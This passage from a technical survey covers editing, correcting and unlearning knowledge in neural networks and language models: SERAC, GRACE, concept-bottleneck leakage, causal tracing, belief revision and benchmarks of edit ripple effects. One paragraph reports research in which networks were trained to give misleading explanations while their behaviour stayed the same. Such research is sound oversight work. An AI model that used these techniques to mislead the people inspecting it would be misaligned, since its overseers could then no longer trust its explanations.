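*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) finds the same imbalance in much larger systems. Mathematicians can give new lemmas to AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing formally checked proofs, but they cannot find out from it why it proposes a particular lemma. Adding knowledge is therefore easier than getting explanations, which is the reverse of the usual situation with trained networks.

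### Corrections kept outside a language model

The same approach works for facts in language models. SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores each correction as text and never changes the original model. A small classifier compares every question with the stored corrections. If one applies, a second, smaller language model answers using that correction; otherwise, the original model answers. A correction such as "the Space Needle is in Paris" should affect a rephrased question about the Space Needle but not a question about another tower, if the classifier has learned which questions the correction covers.

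GRACE, which Hartvigsen and colleagues also introduced in 2022, keeps its memory inside the network. For an input that the network gets wrong, GRACE stores the activations at a chosen layer and a replacement output for that layer, adjusted by gradient descent to give the right answer. Later inputs whose activations fall within a certain radius of the stored ones get the same replacement. If a new correction conflicts with a nearby one, GRACE shrinks the radii so that they no longer overlap. As with the memory of Steinmann and colleagues, the radius determines how far a correction extends. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged. However, its entries are lists of numbers, so a person can delete an entry but cannot understand it by reading it.

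In-context editing needs no extra network, because the corrected fact goes into the prompt and the model reads it along with the question. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues proposed a version that also adds worked examples to the prompt. Some examples repeat a new fact, others apply it to a rephrased question, and others show an unrelated question whose answer should stay the same. The correction is fully readable, and removing it from the prompt undoes it. But the old fact remains in the weights, and the model may still use it instead of the corrected one.

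Like any override, these three methods leave the original weights unchanged. Their defenders can answer that people use the whole system, including the memory, and that it gives the corrected answer. This argument is reasonable for a bank that controls its own software, but weaker for someone who receives only a copy of the weights.

A readable store also needs protection from errors made by the model that writes to it. In *CPUNeSy* (2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues consider systems in which a language model turns a document into facts and rules, and a deterministic program draws conclusions from them. If the model writes down a false premise, the program will derive a false answer from it even though the program's own reasoning is correct.

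CPUNeSy therefore puts a gate in front of the store. At the bank, a model reading an application letter might propose the fact "this applicant qualifies for a loan". The gate would reject it, because only the lending rules may produce that conclusion. The model may propose "this applicant has a steady income", which the gate then checks against the letter. CPUNeSy records the facts and rules behind each derived conclusion, so erasing a fact or rule also removes every stored conclusion that depends on it. Li and colleagues prove this property for their design, assuming the checks are sound.

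In Li and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain in accuracy came from letting a program do the reasoning, which raised accuracy by as much as 35 percentage points on questions that take several steps. The checks mainly made the system withhold doubtful answers. In a test on contracts with the model DeepSeek, checking facts against the source removed a quarter of the wrong answers on which two separate runs had agreed, but the system also left more questions unanswered. The checker in this test was also a language model, and the researchers warn that it can share the biases of the model it checks.

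### Leakage

Editing the readable part, whatever its form, does not revise the network that supplies its facts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 per cent of the birds, compared with 63 per cent for an ordinary network. Using concepts helped because many species share a wing colour, so the same colour appeared on many backgrounds during training. But about 7 per cent of the concept predictions were wrong, compared with 3 per cent on the original photographs, which suggests that the concept network had also partly learned the backgrounds, a fault that editing the label stage would not correct.

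A subtler problem is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something other than the concept. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept network to score "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits that included neither 4s nor 5s. The network was never trained to predict odd and even, but a label stage then had to tell from its two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Because the true concept values were always 0, the label stage should have done no better than guessing, yet it was right 69 per cent of the time.

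This happens because a score such as 0.1 or 0.3 reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". That distance varies by digit, so the label stage can use small differences in the scores to tell digits apart. A missing concept makes this worse. In another test, the right answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had units for only two. It still ranked cases almost perfectly, reaching 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached only 0.875. Joint training had evidently put information about the third concept into the scores for the other two.

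At the bank, leakage could undo the expert's correction. Suppose that, among people who have repaid no loan, the network gives *b* a score of 0.1 for renters and 0.4 for homeowners. Both scores round to 0, so the network's predictions of *b* look perfect. After the expert sets the weight on *c* to 0, the sums for people with a steady income are 2.1 for these renters and 2.4 for these homeowners. Both groups fall below the threshold of 2.5 and get no loan. If the engineers later retrain the label stage on the old decisions, the threshold could fall to 2.25, and the bank would again lend to these homeowners even though the weight on *c* is still 0.

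Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) goes further and holds that models with rounded concepts cannot leak by definition. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives some support for rounding. On two artificial datasets whose concepts were useless for the task, rounding lowered accuracy from a high level to nearly 0.5, as it should have. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded, meaningless concepts could together capture more about the digits than one might expect. They also found that neither adding spare units for missing concepts nor removing the correlations between units prevented leakage.

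Richer concept scores tend to leak more. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage as how much more information predicted concepts carry about the answer than the true concepts do. In one training run, this excess was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck, 0.098 for a design that represents each concept by a list of numbers and 0.108 for a probabilistic design. A fourth design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. So a low leakage score doesn't prove that people can correct the model through its concepts.

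Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales" cannot reliably identify reptiles unless information about scales gets through some other way, so a ban on leakage would make many such models too inaccurate to use. He proposes training models to give good answers both in ordinary use and when all their concepts are set to the true values. Interventions should then work even though the concept scores carry extra information.

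This reply works well for the clerk who corrects a misread document, but less well for the lending expert. Setting *b* to its true value of 0 for both groups of applicants removes the leaked information about their homes, so a model could pass such a test and still favour homeowners whenever nobody intervenes. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that misleading shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a general problem of neural networks, which he does not try to solve.

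Leakage can also be a useful warning. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy with and without rounding. If rounding lowers accuracy a lot, the list of concepts is probably missing something, and an expert can look for it.

One can also revise the concept network. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives formulas that estimate what both stages would have become if training had never included a given concept. The formulas calculate how the weights respond to a slight change in that concept's share of the loss, and use this to approximate removing it completely without retraining. At the bank, this would remove the effect of having trained the network to recognise homes. However, the documents would still mention homes, and the score for a repaid loan could still depend on what they say.

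## Whether an explanation shows what to change

An expert who corrects a surrogate is correcting a description of the network, and that description may be wrong in the cases the expert wants to change. Suppose the bank extracts a list of rules from a large lending network and tests them on 1,000 past applications. The rules and the network agree on 950, a fidelity of 95 per cent. The expert objects to one rule, which grants loans to people with a steady income and a home but no repaid loan. This rule covers 40 of the applications and accounts for 30 of the 50 disagreements. The network therefore approves only 10 of the 40, so the rule describes what the network does in only those 10 cases.

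The overall fidelity does not show this, because the rules match the network on 940 of the other 960 applications. If the engineers train the network on the correction, it will already give the right answer in 30 of the 40 cases. It may have approved the other 10 for a different reason, such as large savings. The 20 disagreements among the other 960 applications could include loans that the network did grant because of a home.

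If a surrogate disagrees with its network on 5 per cent of cases, a rule that covers 5 per cent or less could be wrong about the network's output every time. TREPAN's tree for heart disease agreed with its network on 94.1 per cent of new cases, so a branch covering 5 per cent of patients might be wrong about the network's output for all of them. Measuring fidelity on only the cases that the disputed rule covers would reveal this. In the bank's example, that fidelity is 25 per cent.

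Even a faithful explanation may not contain everything needed to correct a network. It could show that something is wrong, what the network should do instead, or which part of the network to change. The evidence for these three uses differs a great deal.

### Noticing that something is wrong

People do find mistakes by reading explanations. The volunteers who edited Yuksekgonul and colleagues' classifiers did, but they knew they were looking for misleading concepts, and the concepts had names.

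Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image networks to rely on artefacts they had planted, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. None of the methods they tried (heat maps, concept scores and lists of influential training examples) worked reliably, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. An explanation that looks sensible is therefore weak evidence that a network has no such fault. Heat maps also sometimes pointed to an artefact the network did not use.

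Explanations can also change while behaviour stays the same. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) trained image networks further with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading heat maps. The heat maps changed radically, but accuracy hardly fell. The effect extended to new images and to explanation methods the researchers had not targeted.

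A simple version of this trick works on the loan unit. Multiplying its three weights and its threshold by 20 changes none of its decisions on the eight input combinations. But it can greatly change an explanation that measures how much the sigmoid output changes when home ownership changes slightly. For an earner with a home and no repaid loan, this measure falls from 0.24 to less than 0.001, although the decision still depends on the home. The trick would therefore lower a penalty on this measure, but it would raise the penalty of Ross and colleagues from 0.06 to about 400, because that penalty uses log-probabilities.

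Any method that includes the explanation in the loss runs this kind of risk, even if nobody intends to deceive. For instance, when Pahde and colleagues trained VGG-16 to ignore artificial text, the explanation improved far more than the behaviour. Engineers therefore have to test the behaviour to find out whether a correction has worked.

Concept probes can mislead in the other direction, by detecting something the network does not use. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that people train a probe separately from the network, so the probe may pick up a mere correlation between the activations and the concept. Even a perfectly accurate probe can do this. In the distributed version of the bank's network, one unit computes *b* + *c* and another *b* − *c*, and after the engineers' correction only *b* (a repaid loan) affects the decision. A probe can still recover *c* (a home) exactly, as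 half the difference between the two units. An expert who relied on the probe would think the correction had failed. A better check is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the decisions change, as SHIFT does with its features.

### Knowing what the network should do

An explanation describes what a network does, but judging whether the network should do it requires a standard from outside the explanation. In the sugar beet study by Schramowski and colleagues, for example, a plant physiologist had to decide that the background should not influence the network's predictions.

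Many successful corrections did not depend on anyone reading an explanation. In the grey-square tests, Ross and colleagues already knew where the squares were and used that knowledge to make the masks. Such experiments show that a network can be corrected, but not that an explanation would have revealed the need for the correction.

The choice of baseline also matters. *A typology for exploring the mitigation of shortcut behaviour* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods of explanatory interactive learning on common benchmarks. All of them could revise a network, though the best method differed from task to task. However, an uncorrected network is a weak baseline because it never receives the information in the masks. A fairer baseline would use that information without any explanation, for instance by filling the marked regions of the training pictures with random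 values. The counterexamples of Schramowski and colleagues amount to this when a simulated person marks every irrelevant part, and with enough counterexamples the network did as well as with the explanation penalty.

Data that show the right behaviour can replace explanations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved their model more by training it further on suitable images than by removing the misleading concept, and SHIFT with further training only matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Explanations are most useful when such data are unavailable but a person can recognise when the model is using a bad reason.

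### Tests of causal tracing

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that engineers should change a fact where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributes to recalling each fact. They then used ROME to replace each fact, in separate trials at nine layers between the first and the last. They scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

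If the assumption were right, edits would work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits were slightly less successful when tracing effects were stronger (a correlation of −0.13).

This first result is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and other methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, so tracing could have helped far more. Adding the tracing results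 increased the variance explained by at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was clearest in an artificial task that copied the noisy input used in causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same hidden state. The unit that engineers could add to the bank's network would work in the same way, vetoing the unwanted loans without changing the weight on home ownership. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information but does not establish where to change it. They tested short factual prompts on models of up to six billion weights, and warn against assuming the same holds for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

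*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results for models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so a flaw specific to tracing probably doesn't explain the weak correlation in Dream.

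*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a version of Gemma 3 that handles images as well as text, editing layers chosen by tracing gave better results than editing the last three layers on four of five scores. Three of those gains were below half a percentage point. The last three layers are a weak baseline, and they were the only fixed choice of layers in the comparison.

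Tracing may not point to the same layer every time, even for one fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact about the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. These are only a few examples, but such variation makes it harder to choose a layer for a method that edits only one. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) selects layers using the gradients of the old and new answers instead of tracing.

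### Editing a known storage site

One could defend localisation by arguing that tracing fails to find the right place. Several teams have tested this by deciding in advance where a model would store something. Most studied unlearning, which means trying to remove what a model has learned from particular training data.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, proceeded as follows:

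1. They trained a language model on questions and answers about some fictitious authors.
2. They picked a tenth of the model's value vectors at random. These are the lists of numbers that an MLP combines to produce its output.
3. They taught the model about further authors while allowing only this tenth to change, so that it held everything the model had learned about them.
4. They tried to make the model forget those authors, changing either the same tenth or a different random tenth.

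They used four unlearning methods on two models and measured how well each combination removed the target knowledge and kept the rest. Knowing the true site gave no detectable advantage in any comparison (all p-values were above 0.3). Five runs per setting could have missed a small benefit but should have detected a large one. In a further test, they trained the MLPs to reproduce the outputs they had given before the model learned about the further authors. Changing the wrong tenth achieved this about as well as changing the right one.

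Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same for a broader trait, truthfulness. Their model has 1,024 attention heads, small units that work in parallel within the attention layers. They used probes to pick the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Pushing these heads in the "true" direction made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would take this as proof that the probes had found the right heads.

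Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random sets did as well as the chosen one, and both did nearly as well as training that was not restricted to particular heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough on their own, and none of those five had a high probe accuracy. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor has found where a behaviour is located. This also weakens any argument that ROME's success shows causal tracing to be accurate.

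Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested separately whether they could find where a fact was stored and whether that was the better place to unlearn it. They taught a language model invented facts through known sets of weights, either its own or small added matrices called LoRA. Their score for locating the facts was 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet unlearning worked better at the storage site in only 17 of 36 cases, because changing the LoRA matrices worked better in 35 of them. If each set held about half the facts, this would produce agreement near one half. As with the layers in GPT-J, one place was better for almost every fact, wherever the model had stored it.

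### Whether the old knowledge comes back

The strongest defence of localisation is that researchers have looked for the wrong parts of the model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, and found that edits based on it often did no better than updating the whole model. They argue that tracing tends to pick out the parts that turn a known fact into an answer, and that engineers should instead edit the earlier layers that look the fact up. To find those layers for facts about athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and noted where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

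They then fine-tuned different parts of three language models to change which sport the models associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. They kept the number of trainable weights equal for most of the alternatives, which included random parts. When tested with multiple-choice questions instead of the original wording, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer at least 40 percentage points more often than models edited in the other ways.

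Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten facts returned in the models whose edits were guided by tracing, compared with about 20 per cent in those edited at the lookup layers. Probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited by tracing, but rarely from the models edited at the lookup layers. This probe result is less independent, because the researchers had also used probes to choose the lookup layers.

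The advantage did not hold when the task was to change the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player; most choices of location then performed about equally. The relearning test was informative only for the selected athletes, because in the other tasks relearning was either too easy or too hard after every kind of edit.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports the idea that a correction is fragile if it leaves the stored knowledge in place. It reports that existing unlearning methods barely alter the weights that encode a concept and mostly suppress the concept as the model runs. Deleting those weights removed the knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts.

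In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models to store invented people's personal details in weights chosen beforehand. Existing methods for removing these details, including AlphaEdit, mostly failed to target the right weights, with the best scoring 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. A method given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915, and fewer email addresses resurfaced after its use when the researchers trained the model further on other people's details. But the strongest existing method was just as good at keeping phone numbers and driving licences from resurfacing. The method given the locations also used a different loss, so its advantage may not come from location alone.

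These results can be reconciled with those of Lee, Hwang and colleagues, who measured forgetting and retention but not whether the knowledge returned. A change in many places may be enough to alter an answer, while a lasting correction may depend on changing the source. In the bank example, if later training weakens the added veto unit, homeowners will get loans again, because the weight on home ownership is still 1. If that weight is set to 0, losing the veto will not bring those loans back.

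### Predicting the effect of a change

Engineers can also estimate what a planned update would do in each part of the network without asking where the knowledge is stored. Qian and colleagues do this with an Intervention Score. For each group of weights, they use gradients to estimate how far the update would remove the unwanted knowledge, how much it would harm knowledge worth keeping, and how much it would disturb neutral behaviour. The score is the predicted removal minus the predicted harm, divided by the disturbance. A group with a removal of 0.5, a harm of 0.1 and a disturbance of 0.2 scores 2, while one with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 scores only 0.5, despite its higher predicted removal.

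The best place to make a change depended on the loss. Two closely related unlearning losses led to selections that shared only about 14 per cent of their combined members, so an explanation of the network alone could not have supplied both.

With a further step that can revise the selection during training, the method beat ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons. But it beat a random choice by just 0.005 with one loss and 0.007 with the other. It beat choosing the weights that seemed to hold the knowledge by 0.033 and 0.162, so random weights did better than those weights. Qian and colleagues treat these margins as descriptive because the margins combine results from separate evaluations.

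### Experiments that would settle the matter

In the missing experiment on location, researchers would place knowledge in known weights, as Boglioni and colleagues did. They would then apply the same loss to four versions of the network, changing the weights that hold the knowledge, a random set of equal size, weights chosen by predicted effect, or the whole network. After matching the versions for how much other knowledge they kept, they would retrain each on half the corrected facts and measure how much of the other half returned. If changing the weights that hold the knowledge worked no better than changing random ones, engineers could stop looking for where knowledge is stored. If it worked better, researchers would have to repeat the test on knowledge from ordinary training, which may not be stored in one place. Guo and colleagues have already done much of this second test for facts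 about athletes.

A separate experiment would test whether explanations help people notice faults. Researchers would plant hidden faults in some networks and leave others sound. They would then give reviewers a network's true explanations, explanations from a different network, or only the network's answers. All reviewers would have the same amount of time, and the researchers would count false alarms as well as faults found. They would then train each network on its reviewers' corrections and test it on cases the reviewers had not seen. The explanations would be useful if reviewers who saw the true ones produced better networks than those who saw only the answers.

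## Whether a revision reaches its consequences and spares the rest

Suppose engineers know which weights to change and edit a language model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. The model should also place the tower in France and name the Seine as the river running through the tower's city. It should still give the tower's correct height and keep Seattle's other buildings in Seattle. An edit can fail by leaving out some of the consequences, by changing answers that should stay the same, or both. The new location doesn't determine the answers to some other questions, such as who paid for the tower.

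### The AGM standard

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory, now called AGM after their initials, of how a perfectly rational agent would change its beliefs. The agent's beliefs form a set of sentences that includes everything that follows from them. *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (2019) distinguishes three ways to change such a set. Expansion adds a sentence even if it contradicts the others, contraction withdraws a sentence, and revision adds a sentence and adjusts the rest to keep the set consistent.

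Revision has to meet three main demands:

- Success: the agent believes the new sentence afterwards.
- Consistency: the resulting beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
- Minimal change: the agent gives up no more than it has to. If the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all.

Suppose an agent believes that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that nothing is in two cities at once, and then learns that the Space Needle is in Paris. It must accept the new information, and to stay consistent it must give up either the tower's old location or the rule about two cities. Logic alone permits either choice. The usual advice is to give up the belief that explains least, which here is the old location, because the rule applies to everything. But Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model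 Editing* that philosophers have never agreed on a general way to make this choice.

### Belief change for classifiers

*On Belief Change for Multi-Label Classifier Encodings* (Coste-Marquis and Marquis, 2021) shows with a small example that AGM revision doesn't work well for a classifier. The bank's loan rule has the same problem. The old rule grants a loan exactly when the applicant has a steady income (*a*) and either a repaid loan (*b*) or a home (*c*). The corrected rule grants one exactly when *a* and *b* are both true. The two rules disagree only about applicants with a steady income and a home but no repaid loan. Because they agree about everyone else, they count as compatible, and minimal change requires keeping both, which implies that no applicant of the disputed kind exists. The revised classifier would handle seven of the eight combinations of inputs and have no answer for the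 one that the expert wanted to correct.

Coste-Marquis and Marquis therefore define a different operation, rectification. Its main requirements are:

- The result must still give exactly one classification for every input.
- If the old classification of an input already agrees with everything the expert's statement implies about it, that classification must stay.
- If it doesn't agree, the new classification must match whatever the expert's statement implies.
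- A self-contradictory statement must change nothing.

When a classifier has a single yes-or-no output, only one operation meets these requirements. It gives the expert's answer for every input that the expert's statement decides, and the old answer for all others. *Rectifying Binary Classifiers* (Coste-Marquis and Marquis, 2023) studies this case. If both the classifier and the correction are Boolean circuits (networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates), building the corrected circuit takes time proportional to their size.

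When a classifier has several outputs, correcting one also corrects the outputs that depend on it only if the expert states how they are connected. Suppose the old classifier also opens a repayment account for everyone who gets a loan. If the expert states only the new loan rule, an operation that changes as little as possible will refuse the homeowner's loan but still open the account. The expert would have to add that only people with loans get accounts.

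Rectification also needs a circuit that makes the same decisions as the network. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) notes that such circuits exist for some types of neural network, and Shi and colleagues derived them for small networks. However, Coste-Marquis and Marquis then use the circuit to classify, so the bank would replace its network instead of revising it. Other applications use decision trees. *Rectification for Decision Trees*, part of the software documentation from the two researchers' laboratory, CRIL, uses a credit-scoring tree that considers income, a repaid loan and a permanent job. Audemard and colleagues (2026) use rectification to distil boosted trees, which combine many small trees, into a form that is quicker to explain.

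Schwind, Inoue and Marquis (2023), in *Editing Boolean Classifiers*, propose similar requirements for correcting a classifier when it mislabels a particular case.

Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, question whether a person's correction to rules extracted from a classifier should always succeed. They would give a developer debugging the classifier the last word. When several experts are evaluating it, the system should weigh their feedback against its existing knowledge. For a system in wide use, they would let feedback fill gaps but not overturn existing knowledge. They warn that accepting only part of a correction could introduce bias, for example if a rule meant for a whole population ended up covering only an ethnic minority.

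They also allow the extracted rules to be imperfect. A rule is "τ-coherent" if the classifier agrees with it in at least a fraction τ of the known cases it covers. The bank's disputed rule about homeowners matched the large lending network in 10 of 40 applications, so it would fail for any τ above 0.25. But their paper reports no experiments, and the feedback changes only the set of rules. They suggest that a growing distance between the rules and the classifier could show when to retrain.

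### Tests of ripple effects

Language models hold too many facts for anyone to check every answer after an edit. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests facts within two steps of the edit. The table applies the paper's six tests to the Space Needle.

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | The tower is now in France. |
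| Composition with facts about the new object | The river in the tower's city is the Seine. |
| Composition through another subject | The tower built for the 1962 World's Fair is in Paris. |
| Aliases | The answer is the same when the question uses another name for the tower. |
| Preservation | If an edit adds an architect, the existing architects remain. |
| Relation specificity | The tower's height stays the same. |

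The benchmark contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 altered facts about random subjects and 1,000 altered facts about popular ones, with about 19 to 27 questions for each edit. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question. They also required that the model could give the other facts needed for each answer before the edit, so a wrong answer afterwards can't be explained by the model having lacked those facts from the start.

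The weight-editing methods tested averaged between 38 and 66 per cent, depending on the model. All did well on aliases. But ROME, which rewrites one matrix in a language model, scored only 26.5 per cent on logical generalisation in GPT-2 XL and about 38 per cent on each kind of composition. Logical generalisation was harder for popular subjects. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 per cent on random subjects and 5.5 per cent on popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

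ROME also scored 37.6 per cent on relation specificity in GPT-2 XL, so most of the answers that should have stayed the same were wrong after the edit. The original ROME tests could not detect this damage because their neighbour questions concern other subjects. ROME changes the value stored under the subject's key, and questions about the tower's height probably use much the same key as questions about its location.

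*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes to correlations between a model's internal representations. It calls these changes ripple effects, a term Cohen and colleagues use for changes that ought to happen.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights. LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, scored 29 percentage points higher with a prompt beginning "Imagine that" than after a ROME edit. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't count as a revision, but the result shows that the model can work out many of the consequences when the prompt states the new fact. Poor reasoning alone therefore can't explain the low scores after ROME.

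When the model failed after editing, it seldom just repeated the old answer. Among 200 failures of ROME in LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5 per cent, an evasive one such as "unknown" in 45 per cent, and a wrong or unrelated one in the rest.

### Comparison with a Bayesian agent

Some edits have no agreed consequences to test. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The edit doesn't determine whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The right conclusion may also depend on the model's existing beliefs, which editing tests seldom examine. It may even be unclear whose beliefs an edit changes, since a language model trained on many people's writing may imitate different authors in different contexts.

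They also object that nearly all tests, including CounterFact, replace true facts with false ones. Earlier research had found that inserting falsehoods into a model is easier than correcting its mistakes, so these tests may overstate how well editing corrects errors.

To get definite answers, Hase and colleagues invented a world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation. They trained a small language model on 204 million tokens of text about this world, until it could reproduce over 90 per cent of the 100,000 basic facts. They then fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by fixed rules, to the same text.

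The Bayesian model works by counting. If a person and a relation appear with object o a total of n<sub>o</sub> times, the probability of o is:

(n<sub>o</sub> + 1) / Σ<sub>j</sub> (n<sub>j</sub> + 1)

Suppose there are four universities, and a woman appears at university A five times in the text and at university B once. The probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for each of the others. If 70 per cent of B's students become politicians, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere, she is a politician with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22. An edit that places her at B counts as up to 1,000 new observations. That raises the probability of B to 0.99 and the probability that she is a politician to about 0.70.

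Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the language model with a rank-one change to its MLP matrices. The model learned the requested fact every time, and facts about other people barely changed. But when the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model gave the new answer only 1 per cent of the time. In the example, it would learn the woman's new university but would almost never change its answer about her occupation.

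The model had only 83 million weights, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. It was also inconsistent before anyone edited it. For example, the probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation often failed to add up to 1. The edit therefore didn't cause all the logical errors, though it made some worse.

### Realistic questions

Even a direct question may be harder than the usual tests suggest. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from ordinary question-answering datasets and edited three language models to correct their own mistakes. The usual tests have several features that make success easier:

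- They repeat the wording of the edit, without the instructions that normally come before a question.
- They supply the correct earlier tokens at each step. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets "Horacio" wrong, the test still supplies "Horacio" before asking for the next token.
- They cut off the output at the length of the right answer.
- They give partial credit for matching tokens.

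In the realistic test, the model wrote an answer after some instructions and stopped by itself. Another language model then judged the answer. The table gives results for Llama 2 with seven billion weights. MEND uses a separate network to calculate the edit, and WISE adds a memory to the model.

| Method | One edit, usual test (%) | One edit, realistic test (%) | 1,000 edits, realistic test (%) | Unrelated knowledge after 1,000 edits (%) |
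|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

In the realistic test, single edits corrected an average of 38.5 per cent of the mistakes. Fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT corrected more than half, while GRACE corrected almost none.

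The cut-off explains much of the difference between the tests. When Llama 3 was edited with ROME and prompted with instructions, 78.3 per cent of its answers were right if the researchers cut them off at the correct length, and 55.6 per cent if the model stopped by itself. Asked for the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, one edited model gave the target answer, "Mary Kom", but went on to say that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. A user might still find such an answer useful, but the edit has not cleanly replaced one fact with another.

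### Damage from repeated edits

The last two columns of the table show the results after 1,000 edits made one after another. ROME and MEMIT lost nearly everything, including the corrections. GRACE, which keeps corrections in a separate memory, preserved all unrelated knowledge but hardly corrected anything. Fine-tuning kept about half the corrections but ruined the rest of the model's knowledge. The average success rate across all methods and the three models was about 9 per cent.

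Belief revision rules out this kind of collapse. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) proves that a revision can never reduce an agent with some beliefs to complete ignorance if it always accepts the new information and changes nothing when that information is trivially true. An editing method has no such guarantee, because it changes weights that other facts also depend on.

Yang and colleagues observed the damage building up when they used MEMIT to make five batches of 20 edits to Llama 3, retesting the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well at first, but its score fell sharply as later edits disrupted it. The later batches also worked less and less well. MEMIT performed best when it stored all the edits in a single batch, but even then no method reached 30 per cent with 1,000 edits. Batching also helps little when corrections arrive one at a time, as they usually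 would.

AlphaEdit is meant to prevent this damage, and it scored high after 2,000 edits to Llama 3. However, its developers' test only compared the probabilities of the new and old answers, without requiring the model to write the new one. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so its high score may not contradict these results.

### Forgetting under further training

Gradient descent causes a similar problem, catastrophic forgetting, when the loss covers only new examples and so doesn't penalize changes to the network's earlier answers. For example, the training step that corrected the bank's loan unit on a homeowner with no repaid loan also made the unit refuse earners who had repaid a loan but owned no home.

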